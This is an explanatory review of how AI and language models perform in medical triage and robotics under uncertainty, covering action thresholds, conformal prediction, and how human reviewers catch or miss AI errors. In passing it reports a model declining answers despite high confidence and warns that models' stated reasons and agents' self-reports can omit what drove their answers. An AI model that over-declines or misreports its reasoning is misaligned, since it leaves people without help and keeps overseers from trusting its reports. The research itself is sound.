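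Ignoring arrival by ambulance would also be a mistake. Sax and colleagues found that, with vital signs and other factors held constant, ambulance patients were 9% more likely than others to be under-triaged and 32% less likely to be over-triaged. This suggests that nurses gave arrival by ambulance too little weight. The greater danger is treating arrival by car as a sign that a patient is less ill. If members of one group avoid ambulances because of the cost, more of their seriously ill patients will arrive by car, and the model will underestimate how ill they are.

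### How the patient's tone changes the advice

Patients describe the same illness in very different ways. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences affect the advice patients get. Ten doctors and five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. The majority answer of three doctors counted as correct.

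On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. The comparison gave the doctors an advantage, because each doctor's own vote counted towards the majority that determined the right answer. However, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, so a hospital that used one to reduce its workload might end up with more visits and tests.

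When the researchers made the patient's message more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. Part of this could be reasonable, since a more dramatic message may suggest a more serious illness. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same after rewriting. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, averaged across four kinds of rewrite that included changes of gender and an anxious tone.

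The steadiest model, MedGemma-27B, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so a hospital can't choose a model on steadiness alone. Tone matters especially in emergency calls, where a calm caller and a panicking one may describe the same injury.

Information in a real assessment also arrives gradually, as the nurse asks questions. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage conversations and concluded that they rely too heavily on the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming, and fail to take other evidence into account. Such a model might keep treating a case as back pain after the patient mentions numb legs.

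### A disputed test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that gives health advice to the public, including how urgently to seek care. Within weeks, OpenAI said about 40 million people were using the tool every day. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports the first independent test, which used 60 written cases in 16 variations each. The tool recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. Its suicide alerts also appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves.

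Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the 51.6% emergency figure came from variations of only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a doctor who reviewed the cases disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

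The researchers then gave the original 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the cases and whether the model answered with a letter or in its own words.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
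| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

In all the "under-triaged" emergencies in the third row, the model advised getting care soon, usually the same day. Many answers were conditional, such as telling the patient to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored the free-text answers, put this advice in the "within 24 to 48 hours" category. That seems unfair for a chatbot, because the patient could check their blood sugar and reply.

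An autonomous system has to place each patient in a queue. If it converts a careful written answer into too low a level of urgency, the patient waits too long. Asking the model for a letter instead isn't always safer. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 letter answers. A designer therefore has to test the exact format the system will use.

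Missing measurements were a more consistent problem. The cases came in pairs, one with measurements such as blood results and one with symptoms only. When answering in free text, the models were right 84.7% of the time with measurements and 72.6% without, and every model did worse without them. The models did sometimes try to get the missing information, and 37% of their free-text answers contained a direct question. This is more encouraging than the result of the multiple-choice test by You and colleagues, in which models seldom chose to ask for more information.

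A chatbot's stated confidence gives little warning of these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The chatbots answered "high" 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency. A nurse who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would have caught none of these 23 errors.

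### Where models match clinicians, and what happens with real patients

On written cases, models now match clinicians in several respects. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was slightly more accurate than the doctors in the test by Gourabathina and colleagues. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a model that agreed with the Bordeaux nurses about as well as human experts agree with each other in published studies. It scored 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.61 to 0.81 for people.

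Better instructions can also improve accuracy. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone had to see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the 60 cases reached 90.0%, though in a single run. Doctors might not do better on those cases. When the reviewing doctor examined 15 disputed answers, the doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the test's accepted range for only six.

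All three comparisons measure agreement with people's judgements. They don't show whether patients would recover sooner or die less often if a model ordered the queue. A nurse in a hospital can also see signs that no written case contains, such as pale skin or a struggle to finish a sentence, and can check the patient again ten minutes later.

Software was already helping with triage before LLMs became common. Lee and colleagues cite its use at Johns Hopkins in 2022, and Sax and colleagues cite an electronic system that was better than the ESI at identifying patients who needed a hospital bed. LLMs have reached the public faster through chatbots, where the patient decides whether to follow the advice. Guey and colleagues used invented transcripts of emergency calls, so their results show how labels can change a call's priority but not how often a real dispatch system would send help too late.

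Including real people in a test can change the result considerably. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, from the CODEX centre at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses a randomised study of LLMs as medical assistants for the public. An earlier version of that study was titled "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions". A chatbot may be able to identify dangerous symptoms but still give bad advice because the user didn't mention them, or it may give good advice that the user misunderstands.

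A hospital could test a model on real patients without letting it affect their care. The model would rate each patient at the same time as the nurse, from the same information, and nobody would see its answer. Researchers could then apply the rules from the Californian study to both ratings, using the treatment each patient turned out to need. This would show whether the model catches any of the critically ill patients whom nurses miss, and how many extra false alarms it raises.

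## Turning an uncertain prediction into an action

The same probability can call for different actions because some mistakes do far more harm than others. A 5% chance that a patient is having a heart attack justifies a quick test, but the same chance that a visitor is an intruder doesn't justify calling armed police. Designers therefore need rules for when a prediction is good enough to act on and what the system should do when it isn't.

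### The action threshold

Take a system that has to decide whether to send someone help. Let p be the probability that the person needs it, C_false the cost of helping someone who doesn't need it, and C_miss the cost of failing to help someone who does. On average, helping costs (1 − p) · C_false and withholding help costs p · C_miss. Helping is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

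The action threshold is the probability of need above which the system should help. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule behind it, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. If failing to help someone in need is 99 times as bad as helping needlessly, the threshold is 1%. A system that waits until need is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

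People often find it easier to choose a threshold than to put a number on how bad a missed illness is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 80% is four times 20%. By the same reasoning, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold makes an untreated disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If somebody chose a threshold by intuition, a hospital can use this calculation to check whether its doctors would defend the weighing of harms it implies.

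The formula can give the wrong answer when p is wrong. Suppose the threshold is 1%, with a loss of 99 for failing to help someone who needs it and 1 for helping someone who doesn't. The model gives an atypical person a 0.5% chance of needing help, but the true risk is 5%. The system withholds help, for an average loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95. Helping would have meant an average loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Out of 1,000 such people, about 50 would need help and not get it.

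That error is only 4.5 percentage points. If the model predicted a 30% risk for someone whose true risk was 60%, the error would be much larger, but the person would still get help. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that an error that crosses the threshold changes the decision, while a larger one on the same side may not. Average measures of calibration can't show whether errors cross the threshold. If one person in ten had the 4.5-point error and everyone else had a perfect prediction, the expected calibration error would be at most 0.0045, which looks excellent.

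One remedy is to use a range of plausible probabilities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does this for question answering: the model answers only if its lowest plausible chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For decisions about help, the cautious choice is to use the top of the range. If a patient's plausible risk runs from 0.1% to 6%, the expected harm of withholding help could be as high as 5.94, while the expected harm of helping is at most about 1, so the system helps. For an accusation, where acting is the more harmful mistake, the system would use the bottom of the range. This protects an atypical person only if the range includes their true risk.

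A low threshold also sends help to many people who don't need it, including 99 in 100 of those whose risk is exactly 1%. That may be acceptable while ambulances are idle, but C_false rises when they are busy, so the threshold should rise too.

### Why a separate program should apply the costs

Language models often misapply the penalties for different mistakes when a designer puts them in the prompt and lets the model decide. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models on 200 cases, such as a student at risk of dropping out. They first asked for a probability, then gave the same evidence in a fresh prompt, added the penalties and asked for a decision. For the student, the penalty was 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should have chosen support whenever the probability of dropping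 out was above 9.1%.

The models often chose actions that contradicted their own probabilities, and those probabilities shifted when costs were introduced, although the evidence hadn't changed. Training on worked examples substantially reduced both problems, even on subjects that weren't in the training data. Yamin and colleagues report that the largest models were fairly consistent, though imperfect, in earlier tests.

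*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was too cautious in a similar test. It was told to decline to answer when its confidence was below a stated threshold. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%, it still declined half the time. A program that compared the two numbers would never have declined. It is safer for the model to supply the probability without being told how bad each mistake would be, and for a separate program to apply the threshold.

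The same method can handle more than two actions. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sets out the costs for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it:

| Action | Instruction is clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, then under these penalties the robot should carry it out when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuse when that probability is below 40%, and ask in between.

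Derner tested this rule on the text decisions of three small models. On household instructions, the rule's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling a model the costs. With the rule, the system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The rule had a clearly lower cost than the alternatives in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 when Derner applied it to new kinds of robot without adjusting it. It also needed 11 model responses per decision instead of one.

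Derner also found a problem with a common way of measuring confidence, which is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. In many cases all ten agree, so these cases all get the same probability after calibration. If that probability is below the threshold for acting, the robot never acts. With two of the six model set-ups, a system that used only this measure carried out none of the clear instructions.

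### Robots that ask when several answers remain

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the true answer, for example 90% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to decide when a robot should ask a question. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

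1. The LLM proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The LLM receives the five options as a multiple-choice question, and the program reads the probability it assigns to each.
3. Before using the robot, the researchers do the same for N practice cases with known answers. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the LLM gave to the right answer.
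4. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here ε is the error rate that the designer will accept. Call this score q.
5. In a new case, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

With 99 practice cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.93, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 7%. If the LLM gives the plastic bowl 80% and the metal one 15%, the program keeps both, so the robot asks which one to use.

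If the new case comes from the same source as the practice cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. This guarantee holds even if the LLM's probabilities are poor. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, the system needed help in 86% of kitchen cases instead of 67%, but its plans still met the 85% target.

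In 50 trials of sorting toy food according to a person's preferences, the robot succeeded 74% of the time, close to its target of 75%, but asked for help in 92% of the trials. Without any help, it succeeded 38% of the time.

Even if the target is met overall, it may not be met in the cases where the robot acts without asking. Suppose the sets contain the true answer 90% of the time, and half of them contain only one option, so the robot acts without asking. If all the errors are in that half, 20% of the robot's unassisted actions will be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene and the person's answers are correct.

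Later systems try to ask fewer or better questions. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) keeps a set of possible intentions, but the robot asks only if they would lead to different actions. If the person might be sorting by "vegetables" or by "produce", and both go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to ask. This reduced requests for help by 5 to 30% compared with other methods. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the LLM to produce smaller sets.

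*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a third response, in which the robot requests a physical correction because none of its planned movements would do what the person wants. One of its examples shows how a model can overlook an atypical person. The user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, but every planned movement uses the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favoured that hole and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed.

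The researchers' solution was to have the model list the possible intentions before it judged the movements:

P(movement) = Σ P(movement | intention) · P(intention)

If the model gives left-handedness a probability of 10%, "none of these" also gets about 10%, which could be enough to keep that option in the set and make the robot ask. Listing intentions helps only if the model's list includes the unusual one. In trials with ambiguous instructions, letting the calibrated system ask questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version. Training the robot on people's physical corrections added another 15 points in the two tasks that used a real robot. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning worked badly because it often made the robot ask almost every time.

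### Coverage for each group

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the truth. Like calibration, it can be good overall but poor for atypical people. If coverage is 93% for the nine-tenths of people who are typical and 63% for the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%. Among 1,000 people, the sets would miss the truth for 63 of the 900 typical people and 37 of the 100 atypical ones.

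In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller gaps of this kind in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They predicted ranges for later brain and memory measurements in two groups of patients and volunteers, 1,058 people in total. With standard methods, overall coverage was on target, but coverage for the high-risk group fell short in 57 of 68 checks. In one check with a 90% target, coverage was only 83% for people with severe symptoms.

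Some groups are harder to predict than others. A shared cut-off will be too strict for a group with larger errors, and collecting more data won't fix this. The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group from its own practice cases.

That remedy creates a problem for small groups, because a 90% target requires at least nine practice cases per group. If a group has only five and the program uses the largest of their scores, coverage is 5/6, or 83%. To guarantee 90%, the set would have to include every possible answer. Such a set is useless to a doctor who wants to know how a disease will progress, but a robot with five options can still act on it by asking a person every time.

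Nine cases give the intended coverage only on average over many possible samples. Any one sample of nine has a 13% chance of giving true coverage below 80%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the error in a group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

The method in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) achieves the chosen coverage in every group on a finite list, even when the groups overlap. As with calibration by group, someone has to write the list, and the system has to identify each group's members. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of person without further assumptions.

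Zhong and colleagues raised coverage for people with severe symptoms from 83% to 90%, but the predicted ranges became about twice as wide. A robot using wider prediction sets would ask more questions, so atypical people would experience fewer wrong actions but more interruptions.

All these guarantees weaken when the people the system meets differ from the practice cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on the damage. With many practice cases, coverage can fall by at most about

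2d − d²

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event. With a d of 5%, coverage could drop from 90% to about 80%. The robot itself can cause such a change. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that people adjust their movements to a robot's plan, which breaks guarantees based on people who were walking without a robot nearby.

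A related problem arises when a robot makes a series of decisions, because each action changes what it faces next. Ren and colleagues addressed this by treating each sequence of steps as a single practice case and scoring it by its worst step. This works when new tasks are similar to the practice sequences, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that such similarity is less plausible for sequences than for single decisions.

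### Planners that update their confidence

A conformal cut-off normally stays fixed while the robot operates. Other planners adjust their confidence in the human model as they observe the person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents an influential version for a small drone flying near a walking person.

The planner assumes that people usually choose actions that are valuable to them. If Q(u) is the value of action u to the person, the probability that they choose it is

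P(u) = exp(β · Q(u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(u′))

where the sum covers every action u′ that they could take. Researchers traditionally read β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the planner's confidence in its own human model. With a high β, the planner expects the person to take the most valuable action, and with a β of 0 it treats every action as equally likely.

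In a simple example, a person can walk towards the door, which has a value of 1 according to the model, or turn aside, which has a value of 0. The planner initially gives β = 3 and β = 0 equal probability. Then the person turns aside.

| | β = 3 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of walking to the door | 95.3% | 50% |
| Chance of turning aside | 4.7% | 50% |
| Probability of this β before the turn | 50% | 50% |
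| Probability of this β after the turn | 8.7% | 91.3% |

The 8.7% is 0.5 × 0.047 divided by (0.5 × 0.047 + 0.5 × 0.5). Before the turn, the planner's forecast gave the person about a 73% chance of walking towards the door, which is the average of 95.3% and 50%. After the turn, the chance is about 54%. The update doesn't explain why the person turned, but the forecast now covers more possibilities, so the drone keeps farther away. A β of 3 would become the more likely value again after four expected actions in a row.

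Fisac and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, using 48 recorded walks by 16 people. The simulated drone could follow a path only if the estimated chance of a collision was at most 1%. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone with adjustable confidence almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from people and arrived sooner than drones with permanently high or low confidence. However, because the walks were recorded, the people couldn't react to the drone.

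Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made confidence-aware predictions fast enough to cover several people at once, updating them 125 times a second. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, had their robot estimate whether a person was aware of it and willing to avoid a collision. They also reserved half of the forecast's probability for random movement and spread it evenly over 25 possible movements, so each movement had a probability of at least 2%, however unlikely it seemed.

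None of these three planners uses a language model, though a language model could supply the list of places a person might be heading. The planners also have to detect unexpected behaviour early enough to respond, and they wouldn't in the case of the child who waits quietly at the kerb and then runs. A wrong explanation can fit all the behaviour observed so far, as when people's refusal of the whisk looked like general distrust of the robot. When a system predicts medical need or trustworthiness, the first unexpected observation may come only after the harm is done.

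### Defaults, first steps, questions and rules

When a prediction isn't good enough, the system still has to do something. Designers have four main options, and each catches different errors.

| Safeguard | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default action | Uncertain predictions | Confident ones, unless the default applies to everyone |
| Reversible first step | Errors that show up before the next step | Errors that nothing reveals in time |
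| Asking the person | Misunderstood wishes and missing facts | Confident errors that trigger no question, and false answers |
| Independent rule check | Actions that break a stated rule | Permitted actions based on a wrong prediction |

A safe default has to be safe for the person concerned. When a car can't predict what a pedestrian will do, stopping is usually safe, but doing nothing is dangerous for a patient. Refusing entry at a security gate protects the building but shuts out honest visitors. Some defaults can apply whatever the model predicts. For example, one suggestion is that the braking system in the driving simulator should give every pedestrian the safety margin it would give a child.

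Reversible first steps are useful because little is lost if the prediction is wrong. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) simulated a car approaching a place where a pedestrian might be hidden from view. When the planner started with a zero probability that someone was there, the car didn't slow down, and it hit the pedestrian. With higher starting probabilities, the car braked earlier and could speed up again if nobody appeared.

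A first step can protect people even when the model is confidently wrong. In the earlier example, the model gives a patient a 0.5% risk when the true risk is 5%, and the loss is 1 for needless help and 99 for a missed emergency. Suppose a nurse can do a quick check that adds a loss of 0.05, detects 80% of emergencies and never raises a false alarm. At the predicted risk, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.005 × 99, or about 0.15, with the check and 0.50 with no action, so the system orders the check. At the true risk, the check reduces the expected loss from 4.95 to 1.04. The check is worth doing whenever the predicted risk is above about 0.06%, so the system would skip it for this patient only if the model underestimated the risk by much more.

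Asking people what they want works well because they usually know, for example, which bowl they meant. Asking what they need works less well, since a patient may be unconscious, confused or unaware that a symptom matters. Asking whether they can be trusted may be useless, because an intruder can lie. In Derner's table, asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because a person who insists might persuade the robot to carry it out. A rule outside the language model should also trigger the question, because models seldom chose to ask for more information in the triage test by You and colleagues.

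Rule checks don't depend on the human model if they use only direct measurements. The drone optimiser's terrain filter is one example, and a rule that every patient on insulin gets a blood sugar test would be another. Other checks use predictions with a margin for error. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a monitor checks a range of paths a machine might take and overrides the normal controls if any path would break a safety rule. This protects against small forecast errors, but only for rules that somebody has written down.

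### Confident errors that pass every safeguard

Some mispredictions get past all of these safeguards. For example, an older woman having a heart attack without chest pain might tell the triage system that she feels tired and sick. The model gives her a 0.03% chance of an emergency, so even the quick check doesn't seem worth doing. Her prediction set contains only "not urgent", so the system asks no further questions. Her pulse and blood pressure are normal, so no rule stops the system from making her wait. She sits quietly, which fits the prediction that she isn't seriously ill, so the model's confidence doesn't fall. Her case also won't reach a human reviewer if only uncertain cases are sent for review.

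Adding more safeguards that rely on the model's confidence, a broken rule or a visible surprise wouldn't help a patient whose case triggers none of them. She needs a step that happens whatever the model predicts, such as a heart test for every older patient with certain complaints, or a fresh assessment of everyone who has waited half an hour. Such steps take staff time for every patient they cover, including the many who turn out not to need them.

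## How human review catches wrong predictions, and when it fails

Automatic safeguards miss some errors that a model makes with high confidence, so many designers add a human reviewer. For example, a nurse checks the urgency level the software assigned, or an operator approves a drone's flight plan. A reviewer can stop a wrong prediction only if the case reaches them and they can recognise the error and act on it.

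### What a reviewer needs

For human review to catch a wrong prediction, the system must first send the case to a person. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns against assuming that systems will hand over atypical cases, because systems often can't detect the limits of their own abilities. The older woman whose heart attack looked like tiredness is an example of an atypical case.

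Reviewers also need time. Someone who has to check 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has 29 seconds for each.

Reviewers may lack the authority to overrule a prediction in practice, even when the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the European Union paper describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. OpenAI's safety staff allegedly faced a similar problem before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

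Finally, reviewers need evidence other than the model's own summary. If the summary of an emergency call leaves out the patient's numb legs, a reviewer who reads only the summary will probably agree that the case isn't urgent. The reviewer can find the omission by checking the recording or video, or by talking to the patient. The model's stated reasons are a poor substitute for this evidence because they can leave out what decided the answer, as they did in the hiring test. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also cautions against relying on agents' reports about themselves, although it tested only one older model.

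How often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of whether these conditions hold. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit cited in the European Union paper. Suppose a system with only two possible answers makes 10,000 assessments, 500 of them wrong, and officers overrule 500. The agreement rate is 95% whichever 500 they overrule. If they overrule the 500 wrong assessments, they correct every error. If they choose at random, they correct about 25 errors and make about 475 correct assessments wrong.

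### Before, during or after the action

A reviewer can approve an action before it starts, veto it while it is under way, or examine it afterwards.

Requiring a reviewer's approval before the system acts suits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending armed officers to a house. But it delays every case, and a patient can come to harm while the system waits for a busy reviewer.

When a reviewer has a veto, the system acts unless the reviewer stops it. For example, an ambulance can set off at once and turn back if a dispatcher listens to the call and decides that nobody needs it. A veto offers little protection when the system acts faster than the reviewer can respond. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds that a supervisor might need to react. No response counts as approval, so every action also goes ahead when the reviewer is away.

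Review after the system has acted comes too late to protect the first person harmed, but the reviewer has more time and may know what happened next. They can also compare many cases and find an error that repeatedly affects the same group.

Triage can combine all three. A nurse could approve any decision to send a patient home, move waiting patients up the queue at any time, and check a sample of records each month.

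### Where the errors get through

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions and 400 of them are wrong. It sends the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence to human reviewers, and these include 200 of the errors. The reviewers catch 70% of those, or 140. The system acts on the remaining 260 errors, including 60 that reviewers saw but missed and 200 that they never saw.

If E is the number of errors, r is the share that reach a reviewer, and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that become actions is

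E · (1 − r · c)

The table shows what different changes would achieve.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors stopped | Errors that become actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 140 | 260 |
| Reviewers catch 90% instead of 70% | 1,000 | 180 | 220 |
| Two independent reviewers for each case | 2,000 | 182 | 218 |
| Routing finds 80% of the errors instead of 50% | 1,000 | 224 | 176 |
| 1,000 extra random checks of confident decisions | 2,000 | 156 | 244 |

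Suppose a system makes 400 wrong predictions and sends half of them to human reviewers, who catch 70% of the errors they see. Better routing would help most. Even perfect reviewers would leave 200 errors, because those cases never reach them. Raising the share of errors sent to review by one percentage point would stop 2.8 more errors, while raising the share that reviewers catch by one point would stop 2 more. The number of errors stopped depends on the product of these two rates, so adding a point to the lower one always stops more errors.

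Random checks stop few errors directly, because only 200 of the 9,000 confident decisions are wrong. A thousand checks would include about 22 errors, and reviewers would catch about 16. The checks are more useful for finding where the confident errors occur. Suppose that callers who speak through an interpreter account for 500 of the confident decisions and half of the errors among them. The sample would include about 56 of these callers, and they would account for about 8 of the 16 errors caught, a noticeably large share for so small a group. Reviewing all 500 of these cases would then stop another 70 errors, nine times as many per review as random checks.

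Adding reviews can also mean that staff catch fewer errors. If the same staff had to check 2,000 cases and their catch rate fell from 70% to 60%, they would catch 133 errors, fewer than when they checked half as many cases.

The formula also leaves out the errors reviewers add when they sometimes overturn correct decisions. The original queue contains 800 correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly changed 5% of them, they would add 40 errors, and if they wrongly changed 17.5%, they would add as many errors as they removed.

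### How doctors respond to wrong advice

The 70% catch rate in the example may be optimistic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from an LLM-based assistant with links to its sources. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then change their own.

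The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the assistant's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the study's counts imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised trial, in which physicians using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than those without it but did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

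The same counts show how well the physicians reviewed the assistant's answers. The assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions (10%) where the assistant was right. At those rates, the reviewers in the hypothetical example would stop 67 errors and add 83, so the system would do slightly better without them. The comparison is rough, because the physicians were answering exam-style questions and couldn't examine a patient.

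Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes in detail. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and worked through six invented cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice. About 70% of participants consulted it, and those who received the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The comparison group was offered error-free advice, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done with no advice.

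Experience only partly protects reviewers from following an AI's wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI that were deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

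People may also be less willing to correct an AI than a colleague. In an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. The evidence is mixed, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study in which inaccurate advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

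### Whether explanations help

Chanda and colleagues found that sources made physicians more likely to accept an assistant's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the assistant's right answer in 77% of cases if a source seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 92% of cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, and in 35% if one did.

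Trusting the sources was reasonable on average, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw at least one supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. The risk comes from the few wrong answers that seem well supported. The 35% figure is based on only 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 53%. The researchers also didn't assign the apparent support at random, and a wrong answer that seems well supported may be more plausible in other ways too.

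Other results give little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study it cites, LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The European Union paper cites research in which simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, and other research in which explanations increased it. An explanation is most useful if it points the reviewer to something they can check quickly, such as a timestamp in the call recording.

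### Whether judging first helps

The European Union paper suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's answer, if there is time. This seems sensible, but the recent experiments don't show how much it helps. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, and they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant then gave a wrong one. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell whether answering first reduced that number.

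Judging first also leaves a record. A hospital can compare the nurse's first rating, the model's rating and the final rating to see how often the model corrected or misled the nurse. If it has only the final rating, it can't tell whether the nurse agreed with the model or deferred to it.

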